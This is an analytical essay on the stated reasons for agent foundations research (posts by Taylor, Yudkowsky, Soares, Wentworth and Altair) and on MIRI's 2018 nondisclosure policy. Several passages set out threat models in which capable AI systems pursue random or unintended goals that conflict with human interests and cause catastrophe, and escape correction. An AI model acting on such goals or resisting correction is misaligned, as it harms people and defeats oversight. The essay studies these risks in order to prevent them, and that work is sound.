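The research group Dovetail is trying to put more of its reasons in writing. In *How theory can help AI safety*, it says that one of the main challenges for agent foundations is explaining to other people in AI safety how theory can help. Dovetail expects most of its results to be about the general behaviour of AI systems. For example, it might show that under reasonable assumptions the probability of some outcome shrinks exponentially. Engineers could use such a result without calculating an exact number, much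 as programmers avoid an algorithm whose running time grows with the cube of its input size. Listeners often look instead for a direct path from a theorem to the code that an AI company's programmers will write tomorrow, which Dovetail thinks is a mistake.

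## The informal posts that state the reasons

Dovetail's page is one of several attempts to write down the reasons. Between 2017 and 2025, researchers published at least six posts on why agent foundations might matter, most of them on MIRI's blog or on two connected forums, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Together, the six posts give more than one reason.

Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, reviewed this literature, consulted people who had taken sides in it, and sorted the arguments into four "cases":

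- Incidental utility: the research teaches something relevant to AI safety, whether or not other research would teach more.
- Deconfusion: people need to become less confused about minds and agency before they can align advanced AI, even if they never arrive at an exact theory.
- Precise specification: the research will produce a theory exact enough to build an advanced AI system from the ground up.
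- Prediction: the research will produce a theory exact enough to say roughly what any given agent will do.

Precise specification and prediction are special forms of deconfusion. Precise specification needs a theory that lets us understand and predict how at least one advanced AI system will act. Prediction needs a theory that does this for every such system, including those that developers build by methods they don't understand.

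### Reasoning that nobody designed

Jessica Taylor, who co-wrote *Asymptotic Convergence*, wrote her 2017 post after a conversation with Owen Cotton-Barratt and a follow-up with Soares. She distinguished two kinds of reasoning in an AI system. Designers understand its top-level reasoning because they chose the algorithms. Subsystem reasoning arises from those algorithms in ways the designers don't understand. In AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, the search through possible moves is top-level reasoning, and whatever the trained neural network does to judge a move is subsystem reasoning.

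Taylor's argument runs as follows:

1. The first AI systems powerful enough to change the course of history will be good at choosing actions by their consequences.
2. On the usual path of AI development, designers will not understand how the systems do this, so the ability will arise in subsystems.
3. A subsystem that reasons this way will probably come with what amounts to a random goal.
4. The first very powerful systems will therefore have goals that conflict with human interests, and the result will be a catastrophe.

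Agent foundations is supposed to prevent this by finding a simple core of good reasoning that developers can build into the top level. They would still have to give the system the right goal. Taylor also listed three alternatives. People could do the planning themselves and use AI only as a tool, hope that top-level reasoning stays dominant, or try to align a system whose best reasoning is in a subsystem, which was Christiano's approach.

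The second premise has held up well, since the developers of large language models know how they train a network but mostly not what algorithms it learns. But Taylor herself raised a good objection to the need for a theory. AlphaGo's search already deals with a small part of logical uncertainty without one, which causes no trouble, and later algorithms might handle larger parts in the same way. A commenter agreed that subsystems would become cleverer than the top level, but expected them to be a pile of hacks with no simple description, in which case there may be no core to find.

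Taylor also conceded that nobody had made a clean argument for studying decision theory in particular. The choice rested mostly on intuitions that were hard to defend explicitly. Her post therefore explains why somebody might want a theory of good reasoning, but not why the five-and-ten problem is a good place to start.

### Missing concepts

Yudkowsky's *The Rocket Alignment Problem* (2018) is a dialogue set in a world where engineers have built aeroplanes and simple rockets by trial and error, but nobody has discovered calculus or Newton's laws. Beth, who works at the Mathematics of Intentional Rocketry Institute (which has the same initials as MIRI), worries that nobody knows how to aim a rocket at the Moon, and that pointing its nose at the Moon won't work. Alfonso, a sceptic, wrongly supposes that she is worried about high winds or ill-intentioned people developing spacecraft.

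Beth's institute studies how to fire a cannonball so that it circles a perfectly round, airless Earth forever. Alfonso protests that nobody will travel to the Moon by cannon. Beth agrees, and explains that she uses cannonballs because mathematicians already know a lot about them, which is the same reason MIRI gave for using logic. She argues that anyone who could land a rocket softly on the Moon would find the cannonball problem easy. She concludes that nobody is ready to aim a rocket, since nobody can solve the cannonball problem, and that solving it would be a step in the right direction.

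The logic is sound if the first premise is true, but readers accept that premise because they know the same laws govern cannonballs and Moon rockets. Nobody knows whether a single theory governs both MIRI's puzzles and the behaviour of real AI systems. A defender of the dialogue replied in the comments that Yudkowsky only wanted to make his view clear, not to argue that the analogy holds. Another reader noticed that the dialogue never explains why engineers can't launch rockets and learn from the misses. People who worry about AI usually answer that a powerful misaligned system might not leave anyone a second chance, but Yudkowsky left this out.

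Soares stated the argument without a story in his 2018 update. If people build AI systems much smarter than themselves, they will have to aim those systems very precisely, and current concepts of "optimization" and "aiming" are too muddled for this. Developers can build such systems without clearer concepts, just as evolution produced human intelligence without understanding anything. But evolution selected for reproduction and produced people who play video games and use birth control. Soares concluded that somebody has to sort out the concepts deliberately before powerful AI arrives.

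One concept he could not yet make precise was reasoning about reality. AlphaGo is unlikely to take over the world however much computing power it gets, partly because it reasons about a Go board and not about reality. A hunter-gatherer who wrongly believes that spirits fill the forest is still somehow thinking about the real world, but a chess program with a perfect model of the board is not.

Soares also argued that people can resolve confusion of this kind and teach others what they learned. When he was ten, his thoughts about infinity were nonsense, as were those of the best mathematicians of 1700. At 20 he could think about it clearly because he had learned concepts that later mathematicians had worked out. Michael Faraday needed hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams to record his intuitions about electromagnetism, and James Clerk Maxwell later expressed them in three lines.

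Rice and Manheim describe two replies to the deconfusion case. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that other work, such as safety research on machine learning, also makes people less confused. Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, expected MIRI's theories to remain too imprecise to get from an account of agency to a safe AI system. In Rice and Manheim's terms, an imprecise theory supports at most one further layer of reasoning, while a precise one can support two or more, as when economists work up from individual preferences through markets to inflation.

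Soares's examples also have the advantage of hindsight. Anyone can now check that calculus and Maxwell's equations work, but Soares admitted that people would have to judge MIRI's progress mostly by abstract arguments rather than working demonstrations. A researcher who has become used to a confusing subject may feel the same as one who has understood it.

In MIRI's *Embedded Curiosities* (2018), which concludes the *Embedded Agency* series, Demski and Garrabrant made a similar argument about developers with confused concepts, but they separated usefulness from curiosity. They argued that people who judge every question by its practical impact are tempted to build on shaky assumptions because they want a firm plan, while curious people keep returning to whatever makes no sense. Spending some time on puzzles for their own sake can therefore improve research with a practical final purpose.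 Demski and Garrabrant added that curiosity was not their ultimate reason for favouring these problems.

This is an incomplete case for the field. Curiosity can help somebody work on a confusing problem, but people are confused about many things, including consciousness, and curiosity doesn't show which confusion matters for AI. Under *Embedded Agents*, the first part of the series, a reader asked how much of the alignment problem embedded agency covers. Garrabrant, who led MIRI's agent foundations team, deliberately limited his reply, writing that he wanted to avoid seeming to justify his own research in what people might take for an official statement. This was reasonable, but it meant that the person best placed to compare the work with other approaches did not do so there.

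### Definitions that survive optimisation

In *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022), the independent alignment researcher John Wentworth started from a simple plan for aligning AI, in which people label actions as good or bad and developers train a system to do the good ones. He saw two problems with this plan. The system learns to do what looks good to the labellers, who make mistakes. It may also learn a goal that matches the labels in training but not elsewhere.

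Neither problem is serious until the system gets very good at pursuing its goal. At that point, Wentworth expects Goodhart's law to apply, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it. He tells a story about a Soviet factory that was supposed to make as many nails as possible and made tiny, useless ones. When the planners rewarded total weight instead, the factory made nails like lumps of steel.

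His main claim is that some definitions don't break down in this way. Suppose an engineer wants to stop a device from leaking secrets by radio, and makes sure that the leaked signal has zero correlation with the signals inside. This is not enough. If an internal signal X is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1 and the device leaks X², then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(X,X^2)=E[X^3]-E[X]\,E[X^2]=0-0\times\tfrac{2}{3}=0$$

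The correlation is zero, but an eavesdropper who receives a 0 knows that X is 0. If the engineer instead makes the mutual information zero, the two signals are statistically independent and no eavesdropper can learn anything from the leak. Wentworth calls a definition this robust a "True Name".

His argument for agent foundations has four steps:

1. Powerful AI systems will optimise very hard for whatever goals they have.
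2. Rough measures of what people want break down under that much optimisation.
3. Mathematicians can sometimes find definitions that do not break down.
4. Alignment researchers should therefore look for such definitions of human values, or of a substitute such as willingness to accept correction, and of goals and optimisers, so that they can check what a trained system is pursuing.

The search soon leads to the field's usual topics, including world models, counterfactuals and embeddedness.

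One commenter objected that nobody can confirm that mutual information is exactly zero, and that in the physical world it never is. Wentworth replied with a point he had left out of the post: Goodhart problems are about generalisation, not approximation. Suppose the true value of an outcome x is u(x), and a measure û(x) is never wrong by more than ε. Let x̂ be the outcome that scores best on the measure, and x* the one that is really best. Then

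$$u(\hat{x})\ \ge\ \hat{u}(\hat{x})-\varepsilon\ \ge\ \hat{u}(x^*)-\varepsilon\ \ge\ u(x^*)-2\varepsilon$$

If a measure is off by at most ε in every situation, optimising it gives a result at most 2ε worse than the best available, however strongly the system optimises. The danger comes from a measure that is accurate in familiar situations but badly wrong in new ones, because hard optimisation tends to lead to new situations.

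This answers the commenter but does not show that alignment requires True Names. Factories now make good nails because of competition and reputation, which worked long before anyone had a mathematical theory of markets. Wentworth accepted that developers might stumble on a method of alignment in the same way. He thought this unlikely, and warned that without the right definitions nobody would know whether a method had failed until it was too late. Another commenter thought Wentworth was wrong to consider only luck and True Names. If the pressure on an imperfect goal builds slowly as AI systems improve, the commenter suggested, ordinary methods of catching and correcting errors might be enough. Wentworth said he had evidence against several such hopes but left it for another post.

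### Theory without experiments

Alex Altair (2025), who works at Dovetail, tried to explain in *Agent foundations* why his research on a real-world phenomenon involved no experiments. He spends his time reading mathematics, thinking and trying to prove theorems. When people ask what experiments he plans, he feels as if they had asked why he hasn't soldered a prototype.

He reasons that agency, like computation, does not depend on what a system is made of. People have spent their lives among agents, so they have enough information and mainly lack an understanding of it. The powerful agents he worries about do not exist yet, and building one to study would be too dangerous. He does not think existing AI models show the behaviour he wants to explain. He concludes that researchers should first find the right mathematical concepts, as they did for computation, and then prove theorems that help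 engineers build powerful systems that accept correction.

*How theory can help AI safety*, Dovetail's own account, suggests how engineers might use such theorems. A mathematical description of a system that accepts correction would give them a good reason to build a system that fits it, much as Einstein's E = mc² gave physicists a reason to study radioactivity further. Theory can also show that a plan is hopeless. Chaos theory, combined with measurements of the weather, explains why nobody should try to forecast it a month ahead. Dovetail hopes for a similar result about AI systems whose goals are slightly wrong, but acknowledges that none exists.

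A reader from outside the field replied to Altair in a comment. He argued that people remember the few pieces of elegant mathematics that turned out to be useful and forget the rest, and that only evidence can tell them apart. He added that computation might be a rare case of an everyday idea with a neat theory. He also noted that researchers can already test their ideas on two kinds of partly agent-like systems, people and current AI models. If a theory of agency explains nothing about either, he saw no reason to trust it about the first powerful AI systems, which may be just as messy.

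Another commenter answered that Einstein, Galileo and Turing found fundamental concepts mainly by thinking, and that most experiments come to nothing too. The critic replied that theories in physics survived because scientists then tested them. Altair clarified that by "experiments" he had not meant all contact with reality. He constantly worried whether his assumptions were realistic, but after more than three years he still had no theory with claims strong enough to test. He wanted one that made testable predictions about current and near-future systems.

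That aim is hard to reconcile with his statement that current models don't display what he is studying. He could mean that experiments will become useful later, once there is a theory, which would make his position more modest than the post suggests. Cole Wyeth, the AIXI researcher, offered an early example of such a test. He had predicted that language models would do reasonably well at Solomonoff's prediction problem without special training, and he reported that they apparently did, though he called the link to theory very loose.

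Two commenters also disputed Altair's main historical example, that Turing worked out the theory of computation so that people could build better computers. One recalled from a biography that Turing was trying to solve a problem in pure mathematics posed by David Hilbert. Altair said he was not very confident of his version. The example still shows that someone can discover a useful theory without experiments, but it no longer shows that someone can set out to produce one for engineers, which is what agent foundations needs.

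In a reply under another critic's post, *Agent foundations reminds me of continental philosophy*, a defender of the field argued that abstract theory will be necessary because nobody can experiment on a superintelligence that does not exist. This explains why experimental evidence is missing, but it doesn't follow that theory can take its place.

### Momentum or fitness

Several of these arguments assume that intelligence has a fairly simple theory. Ngo named this assumption "realism about rationality" in September 2018, according to *Something like realism about rationality*, a page on Issa Rice's wiki. Ngo compared momentum with evolutionary fitness. Momentum is mass times velocity, and the same formula works for a planet and a tennis ball. Fitness is as important in biology as momentum is in physics, but biologists can't calculate it from a few basic traits because it depends on the whole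 organism and its environment. A realist about rationality thinks intelligence is more like momentum, but Ngo thought it was more like fitness because reasoning looks messy in animals, people and neural networks.

If Ngo was right in 2018, good reasoning probably has no simple core of the kind Taylor described. Wentworth would have trouble finding his definitions, and Altair could not count on agency being as tidy as computation. Yudkowsky's analogy would also be misleading, because the motion of rockets and planets is the standard example of a subject with simple laws.

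The deconfusion argument is less open to objection. Rice and Manheim quote Demski as saying in 2018 that he did not believe in "a true rationality out there in the world". He worked on agent foundations because something still confused him, and because AI safety seemed fairly hopeless while people were so confused. The concept of fitness in biology gives him some support, since it made living things much easier to understand even without a formula. But anyone who defends the research this way has to answer Shah, who doubts that an imprecise theory can help people build anything safe.

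According to Rice's wiki, people cannot agree on what this dispute is about. Ngo later decided that it was mainly about how much people can learn about the AI systems they worry about from the theoretical limit of unlimited intelligence. In a 2025 comment under Altair's post, he wrote that his position had changed dramatically over the last few years and that he now held something close to the view he had criticised. He thought researchers should treat sociology and ethics much more like physics. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, he described the principles of agency as "scale-free", so that people could learn something about alignment from economics and politics.

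In 2018 Ngo clearly understood the reasons but found them weak, since he could name the premise he rejected. When he changed his mind, he described a new view of what people can formalise and did not say that he had earlier misunderstood MIRI.

### One motivation or several

The six posts differ most in what they expect the research to produce.

| Post | What the research should produce | How this would help align a real system | Closest case |
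|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor, 2017 | A simple core of good reasoning | Developers build it into the top level, so that powerful planning does not arise in parts they don't understand | Precise specification |
| Yudkowsky, 2018 | Basic theory, starting with idealised problems | Developers learn how to aim a powerful system before they launch it | Deconfusion |
| Soares, 2018 | Clear concepts of optimisation and alignment | Developers can state the problem precisely and see what they are doing | Deconfusion |
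| *Embedded Curiosities*, 2018 | Concepts of agency that fit an agent inside its world | Developers can analyse their systems and rely less on trial and error | Deconfusion |
| Wentworth, 2022 | Definitions that survive hard optimisation | Developers set safer goals and check trained systems for unintended ones | Prediction |
| Altair, 2025 | Theorems about powerful agents that accept correction | Engineers build systems that meet the theorems' conditions | Precise specification |

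The posts give some of the same reasons for the research. They largely agree that people could build very powerful AI without understanding it, and that such systems would be hard to direct. They also agree that somebody should deliberately seek the missing understanding by working on simplified problems.

They disagree in substance about what would count as success. A clear concept of optimisation would satisfy Soares even if nobody could build an AI system from it, but Taylor's plan needs more than that. Wentworth wants a theory that also applies to systems other people have built. Rice and Manheim report that he explicitly made the prediction case, and they found no MIRI researcher who did. Wentworth compared the theory he wants to statistical mechanics, which lets physicists predict things they could work out from quantum mechanics only in principle.

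Other defenders of the field are just as divided. In one exchange, a mathematician compared agent foundations to quantum mechanics and recommended it as preparation for later stages of the alignment problem, when current intuitions will fail. Someone else replied that the field is mainly about agents that exist today, such as people, animals, markets and to some degree language models. On this view, researchers study idealised agents mostly because the mathematics for realistic ones isn't available. Dovetail also acknowledges that individual researchers may have their own reasons.

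Rice and Manheim combine the cases into a single formula. The research is promising if

$$S\wedge M\wedge\big[\,I\vee(F\wedge H)\vee P\,\big]$$

where S means that AI safety matters and M that safety research on machine learning is unlikely to succeed. The brackets contain three alternatives: an imprecise theory would help (I), researchers can find a precise theory (F) that would help (H), or they can find one that predicts arbitrary agents (P).

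A critic who refutes one of the three alternatives has not refuted the other two. Defenders can sincerely feel that the critic has missed the point, while the critic feels that they keep changing their argument. Dewey's objection about AIXI may be an example. Rice and Manheim read it as an argument against precise theories and thought it could apply to either precise specification or prediction, but Soares mostly argued for deconfusion. Dewey could therefore have been right about precise theories without answering Soares.

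M has to be true whichever alternative someone prefers, but the posts do little to defend it. Soares briefly asserts that systems built on principles like today's would remain too opaque to align, even after major progress on making them robust. Taylor calls her colleagues' disagreement with Christiano quite technical and directs readers to her earlier writing. A reader could understand every post, accept that confusion is dangerous, and still reasonably choose to work on machine learning.

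The formula is also stronger than the claims in some of the posts. Rice and Manheim define every case except incidental utility as a claim that alignment is impossible without this research. In *Embedded Curiosities*, Demski and Garrabrant say only that confused developers would be in a bad position, and Wentworth allows for success by luck. Someone who rejects the claim of impossibility may still agree with Demski, Garrabrant and Wentworth.

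The evidence supports a mixture of shared and separate motivations. Readers can find the same worry in almost any of the posts, but the posts give no single account of how the research is supposed to help. If there were only one motivation, a reader could treat the posts as imperfect descriptions of it, and reading more of them to find what they have in common should help. Because there are several, a reader who merges them may construct an argument that nobody holds, perhaps by taking Taylor's fear of random goals and expecting Wentworth's definitions to follow from it. Such a reader would do better to ask what a particular researcher hopes to produce.

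### How the record is written

Some of the most useful explanations are in comments. Taylor's 2017 post could suggest that MIRI thought developers must understand good reasoning before they can build very capable AI. Soares corrected this in a comment, writing that he would be less worried if he believed it, because he feared that people would build such systems without understanding them. Wentworth's distinction between generalisation and approximation and Altair's statement that he wants testable predictions are also in comments. One reader of Yudkowsky's dialogue had already learned its main point from comments buried in other discussions.

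Authors seldom rewrote the posts themselves. Altair had not changed his sentence about Turing a month or so after the comments on it. Wentworth, though, replaced "precise" with "robust" in a key sentence after a commenter objected, and Demski and Garrabrant expanded *Embedded Agency* in 2020.

The rocket analogy also caused difficulties. MIRI had used it in *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory* (2015), an attempt to turn an early draft of Yudkowsky's dialogue into an essay. A commenter who knew this history thought the essay had not conveyed the idea and preferred the dialogue. But some readers of the dialogue did not realise that its characters had no calculus, so Beth seemed evasive to them. One newcomer found that the dialogue made MIRI's research less convincing and that Taylor's plainer post was much clearer.

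Wentworth complained in 2022 that a newcomer would find only pieces of a worldview scattered across many posts, and one explanation written entirely in metaphor. He thought his own post "mostly fails" too. It gave abstract reasons, but he believed readers would get the intuitions only by following the routes that had led researchers to these questions. Soares gave this kind of history, which the papers left out, for Garrabrant's work on logical uncertainty.

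Few people have tried to bring the material together. Rice and Manheim wrote their paper because they knew of no single resource that listed the arguments and the reasoning behind them. LessWrong's topic page, *Agent Foundations*, was at one point only a stub notice and a list of posts, with Wentworth's first. A version on the Alignment Forum has a short list of the field's open questions and a note that only some people think alignment depends on answering them. Other arguments appeared in even less formal places. *Two Graphs for why Agent Foundations is Important (according to me)* was posted as a short note because it lacked rigour.

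Restatements from 2026 show that the basic questions were still open. In June, one writer argued against the popular compromise that agent foundations needs more contact with experiments. If agency has a self-contained theory, as computation does, the writer argued, researchers can complete it without experiments. If it doesn't, they should drop the idea of a single field and study whatever real questions remain. The argument separates two possibilities that people often blur, but it barely addresses whether a correct theory would be useful. As a commenter pointed out, a theory can be valid without evidence, but it has to describe real AI systems to be useful for aligning them.

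*Toward a Kantian refutation of Agent Foundations* (2026) seeks either a proof that the field's goal is impossible or a clearer idea of where to look. Kant had listed the possible concepts of God and argued that none of them contained enough to prove that God exists. The post proposes a similar survey of concepts of agency, starting with how general each one is. A theory of agency might apply in any universe with the same mathematics, only in universes with physics somewhat like ours, or only to particular machines. Researchers who unknowingly combine ideas from different levels of generality are unlikely to solve anything. According to the post, good introductions to agent foundations and to MIRI's research already existed, but its writer knew of no real introduction to MIRI's general direction and no map of everything the field might include.

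## MIRI's 2018 nondisclosure policy: its rules and reasons

MIRI's own staff were best placed to write the missing introduction to its general direction. In a November 2018 post, however, MIRI announced two decisions that affected different kinds of knowledge. It would keep most of its new results private, and it would no longer make explaining its thinking a priority.

### The rule and its scope

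Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, published the announcement, which several colleagues helped him write. Under the new "nondisclosed-by-default" rule, MIRI would keep most of its researchers' results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit to safety.

AI researchers normally publish unless they have a reason not to, and many post their papers on a free public archive before peer review. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* called MIRI the first AI research group to stop openly publishing all its findings. Under MIRI's rule, even a result that seemed harmless would stay private unless someone had a particular reason to release it.

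The rule applied only to future results and covered most research, but the post did not explain who would make the decisions. In a later comment, Soares said that if everyone involved in a research programme thought it should obviously be public, it should be, without a bureaucratic process. He expected the nondisclosure default to help mainly when a researcher felt uneasy about publishing and would otherwise have to decide too early. He also warned that because machine learning rewards publication, people in the field often call their work obviously safe when the evidence doesn't justify it.

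MIRI's secrecy mainly affected its new research directions, the software-based programme it had started in 2017. Soares named three broad themes. The researchers wanted to find a new basis for optimisation that would be easier to understand and align than current machine learning, and to find parts of thinking that could be made very transparent. They were also running experiments on deeper alignment problems than anyone had previously put into software. Soares mentioned that they wrote much of their code in the programming language Haskell, but said MIRI would not share the technical details any time soon. He wrote that the policy would make it harder for outside researchers who cared about the same problems to work with MIRI on its "other research directions", which seems to mean the new ones.

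Agent foundations research continued to appear publicly. MIRI's review of 2018 describes the policy as covering its research "overall", but lists public work in all four areas of embedded agency, including more than a dozen write-ups on decision theory. Some of the material was meant for learners, including Garrabrant's exercises introducing the field's core ideas and tools, and his history of how logical induction was developed.

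Much of this work probably came out before the announcement in late November, so the list is weak evidence of what the policy allowed. MIRI's later releases are better evidence. MIRI was still publishing *Risks from Learned Optimization* in instalments when it wrote the review, and Demski and Garrabrant expanded *Embedded Agency* in 2020.

The policy also applied to agent foundations. MIRI kept more work private in 2018 than Garrabrant had expected, and it registered no new predictions for 2019 because it found its disclosures too hard to predict. Demski's complaint in 2024 about years of secret research also suggests that the policy affected people on the agent foundations team. The division between a secret programme and a public one is therefore roughly right, but individual researchers could have worked on both.

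### Secrecy before 2018

MIRI had held back results before, including logical induction during the 2016 review. Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member and the president of CFAR, recalled in Soares's post that MIRI had "tried paranoidly" to make sure the theory wasn't dangerous before releasing it, and had done something similar with timeless decision theory, an earlier theory of how agents should choose. She could see why outsiders might find this strange, since logical induction involved only a moderate amount of mathematics and no practical engineering.

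By 2017 the secrecy may have extended to conversations between colleagues. The main source is Jessica Taylor's *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021), written about four years after she left MIRI. By her account, MIRI became very secretive about its research after its leaders came to expect human-level AI sooner. Many of her colleagues had secret projects, and she learned almost nothing about them. She and other researchers were told not to ask each other what they were working on, because someone with a secret project might have to reveal that they had one. Instead, they were supposed to talk to an executive, who could put people with similar projects in touch.

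Taylor also recalled that somebody discouraged her from publishing a blog post about when advanced AI would arrive, on the grounds that discussing the question seriously would make such AI arrive sooner. Nobody pressed her to sign a nondisclosure agreement.

A former colleague who writes as orthonormal confirmed part of this in a reply to Taylor. Soares and Yudkowsky had told the team that some things might have to stay secret, and had taken basic steps to keep secret ideas that might help people build advanced AI as well as make it safe. Orthonormal thought the leaders were worried less about how soon AI would arrive than about competition between DeepMind and OpenAI, which would quickly use any new advance. But orthonormal did not remember any rule against knowing, at least in broad terms, what a colleague was working on, and said this memory might be wrong.

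In the same thread, Soares wrote that he thought Taylor was truthfully reporting what she remembered. He said orthonormal's comment more or less matched his own memory, and that he felt Taylor had misunderstood him in some of her specific claims.

In a later exchange, Soares recalled that the discussions about secrecy began when various researchers wanted to do closed research and had to settle whether a project could keep its results, direction and even list of participants private. They kept returning to these questions, so he told them something like "come to me if you're having trouble" and tried to get them back to work. Taylor replied that she specifically remembered hearing the rule from above at a meeting. She had objected to it, and thought MIRI might have changed it as a result.

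All three agree that MIRI became more secretive but disagree mainly about whether it forbade colleagues to ask. Soares's offer of help and the rule Taylor remembers could be two descriptions of the same arrangement, since both involve going to an executive. Nobody produced a written version from the time.

The alleged rule would have hidden very little. Taylor pointed out that MIRI could have let people say they had a secret project without saying which one. Other commenters noted that military contractors and intelligence agencies often restrict what colleagues can tell each other. One of MIRI's research associates, who received its funding but did not know its secrets, told Taylor that the internal rule was the most worrying part of her account. The associate saw reasons to keep some technical work secret but wanted MIRI to be more open about its management and overall plans. The associate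 also suspected that MIRI was too confident it could avoid going wrong without outside criticism.

### Five reasons for keeping results private

Soares gave five reasons for the 2018 policy. He said he was describing his beliefs and did not expect the post to persuade every rational reader.

The simplest reason was haste. Soares thought advanced AI was likely to cause a catastrophe if people built it badly, and the speed of recent progress had alarmed many of his colleagues. But working privately would be faster only if MIRI had little to gain from outside help. Soares believed that researchers often have to clear up one confusion before they can start on the next, and that small communities usually make this kind of progress. If he was right, adding more people would not speed up the work much.

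He also admitted that delay has drawbacks. The later MIRI releases a result, the less time others have to build on it, and the more likely someone else is to waste effort rediscovering it. A reader who writes as TurnTrout raised the second worry in the comments on Rob Bensinger's *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018), a LessWrong post linking to the announcement. TurnTrout was planning a dissertation on AI systems with limited agency and thought it would be frustrating to duplicate what MIRI already knew.

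Soares also doubted that half-formed ideas would help others much. He compared MIRI's research to Faraday's notes, which most scientists could safely ignore until Maxwell had condensed them. Machine learning researchers had no practical use for logical induction, and readers of MIRI's papers often badly misunderstood why MIRI did the work. He concluded that they were not benefiting much from his "ramblings".

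Faraday's notes are a poor example of something not worth sharing, because, as Soares explained, Maxwell developed his equations by reading Faraday's work. Most readers might have gained nothing from the notes, but physics would have lost a great deal if Faraday had kept them from Maxwell. MIRI's rough explanations had also been useful before. In the Open Philanthropy review, one adviser got a better idea of the problem from the April 2016 blog post than from the paper. Soares was probably right about the average machine learning researcher, but he should have considered the few readers who could use the work.

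His argument from misunderstanding has a similar weakness. If people read the papers and misunderstand their purpose, MIRI could publish less or explain the purpose better. Publishing less makes sense only if better explanations would take too much effort or wouldn't work.

Soares saw better focus as a reason for the policy, though not a major one on its own. He thought MIRI would make faster progress if its researchers concentrated on new work and did not feel they had to justify their intuitions to a wide audience. He believed that early scientific work often came from isolated people, perhaps because they could develop a new way of thinking without constantly translating it into other people's terms. Startup founders had told similar stories about working in secret.

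Ben Pace found this argument convincing. In a comment on Bensinger's post, he quoted the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck, who said that three years of working alone had given him confidence in his own ideas. Pace thought closed research was a very bad way to build the field of AI alignment but a sensible way to make research progress, which was MIRI's stated aim.

Still, researchers can avoid long explanations without keeping anything secret, by posting rough notes and refusing to answer questions about them. Another commenter, Donald Hobson, suggested that MIRI do roughly this once it was confident that an area was safe, because dedicated readers would read even "rough scraps". Writing can also help the research. Soares wrote that the researchers who wrote the logical induction paper became less confused as they wrote it.

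The fear of advancing AI capabilities is a stronger reason for secrecy, because neither rough notes nor better explanations would remove it. Soares used two comparisons to explain why he could not tell in advance whether MIRI's ideas would be dangerous.

MIRI's theory of alignment might turn out to resemble interval arithmetic, which calculates with upper and lower bounds instead of single numbers. For example, if a number lies between 1.9 and 2.1, its square root must lie between 1.37 and 1.45. This tells programmers how large an error could be, but it doesn't make their calculations any faster. In that case, publishing the theory would be harmless, and MIRI should do so as widely as possible. But the theory might instead resemble probability theory, which can't sort pictures of cats by itself but was central to the discovery of machine learning methods that can. If MIRI's ideas had a similar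 influence, publishing them could speed up the development of dangerous AI.

It could take five or ten years to find out which comparison was right, so Soares favoured caution and possibly very long delays. This is reasonable for the new research directions, since MIRI was looking for a method of optimisation as broadly applicable as the one behind modern machine learning, but it is less convincing for a puzzle about two banknotes. Logical induction provides a small test because MIRI had worried about it and then released it. Two years later, by Soares's account, machine learning researchers were not using it. This does not support MIRI's worry, though two years is too short to settle the matter on Soares's timescale.

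This fear is also hard to reconcile with MIRI's urgency. If existing methods were about to produce human-level AI, as some at MIRI thought possible, MIRI's ideas would have little time to influence capabilities research, so secrecy would matter less. If AI was still decades away, the ideas would be more dangerous, but MIRI would also have more time to explain them. Soares recognised the first half of this problem. His colleagues disagreed about how much time was left, and he did not want a policy that was safe only if there was very little. The policy was therefore a hedge, and the arguments for its different parts depended on different assumptions about when human-level AI would arrive.

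Soares's last reason was that people think more freely in private. MIRI's researchers knew that an alignment idea might also help capabilities, and many shied away from ideas whose consequences they had not yet worked out. MIRI tried retreats and rooms where everyone understood that nothing would be shared outside without a long process and everyone's active support. Researchers reported that their thoughts and discussions ranged more widely there. Under the new policy, they could tell colleagues about an idea first and consider its dangers before telling the public. Soares thought this was worthwhile even when the fears later proved silly.

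David Manheim, who later co-wrote the review of arguments with Rice, recognised the problem from biosecurity. He commented under Bensinger's post that specialists avoid discussing some defences in public because doing so might give bad actors ideas, and that keeping private thoughts separate from public ones has a real downside.

The evidence from the closed retreats is limited, however. Soares gave no number of researchers or sessions and no measure of what they produced. People may also think better on a retreat, secret or not, because they are away from their usual work. MIRI could have tested this by comparing closed retreats with open ones, but Soares described no such comparison. The benefit also depends on colleagues being able to talk to each other. If Taylor remembers the 2017 rule correctly, MIRI had at one point restricted the conversations that the later policy was supposed to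 make easier.

### The decision to explain less

In a footnote to the policy, Soares wrote that he and other senior staff had never been very good at explaining what they were doing and why. The change was that they would no longer prioritize trying. MIRI was also encouraging its researchers to treat exposition as secondary in their public work and to worry less about making ideas persuasive or easy to defend.

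This decision was about effort, so it could affect even ideas that nobody considered dangerous. The table shows how much MIRI had shared about four pieces of research by its 2018 review, and what kept outsiders from learning more.

| Research | What MIRI had made public | What limited it |
|---|---|---|
| New research directions | Three broad themes and some working methods | MIRI withheld the technical details |
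| A Bayesian version of logical induction | A short description and an assessment | Nobody had written it up |
| Soares's solution to the original "tiling agents" problem | An announcement that he had found one | He was spending little time on papers |
| *Embedded Agency* | The whole series | No known limit |

The tiling problem, about agents that modify themselves, came from the 2014 agenda. Soares found the solution while working mainly on the new directions. He promised a paper "soon", then corrected himself to "eventually". He was willing to publish the result but had other priorities.

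The same distinction applies to problem framings. MIRI could explain why an alignment researcher should care about logical uncertainty without revealing unpublished results. It had already released the relevant theorem, and Soares had given his central argument for the work in his comments on the 2016 reviews. Newcomers needed somebody to collect the argument, put it where they would find it and answer the usual misunderstandings. The nondisclosure rule did not prevent this, but the decision to explain less made it less likely.

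Soares justified the lower priority partly by comparative advantage. He thought most work motivated by concern about AI safety was already outreach, so MIRI could contribute more by working directly on the technical problems. This is a good argument for leaving other people to explain AI risk to the public. It is a bad argument against having MIRI explain its own choice of problems, because Dewey had tried to explain that choice for more than 100 hours, with MIRI's help, and failed.

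A serious counterargument is that in this kind of research, the framing may itself be the result. Soares wrote that "precisely naming a problem is half the battle". If a MIRI researcher found a much better way to describe the alignment problem, that description would count as a discovery, so the nondisclosure rule would apply to it, and outsiders could not tell that they were missing it. Secrecy can also weaken an explanation by keeping its best examples out of it.

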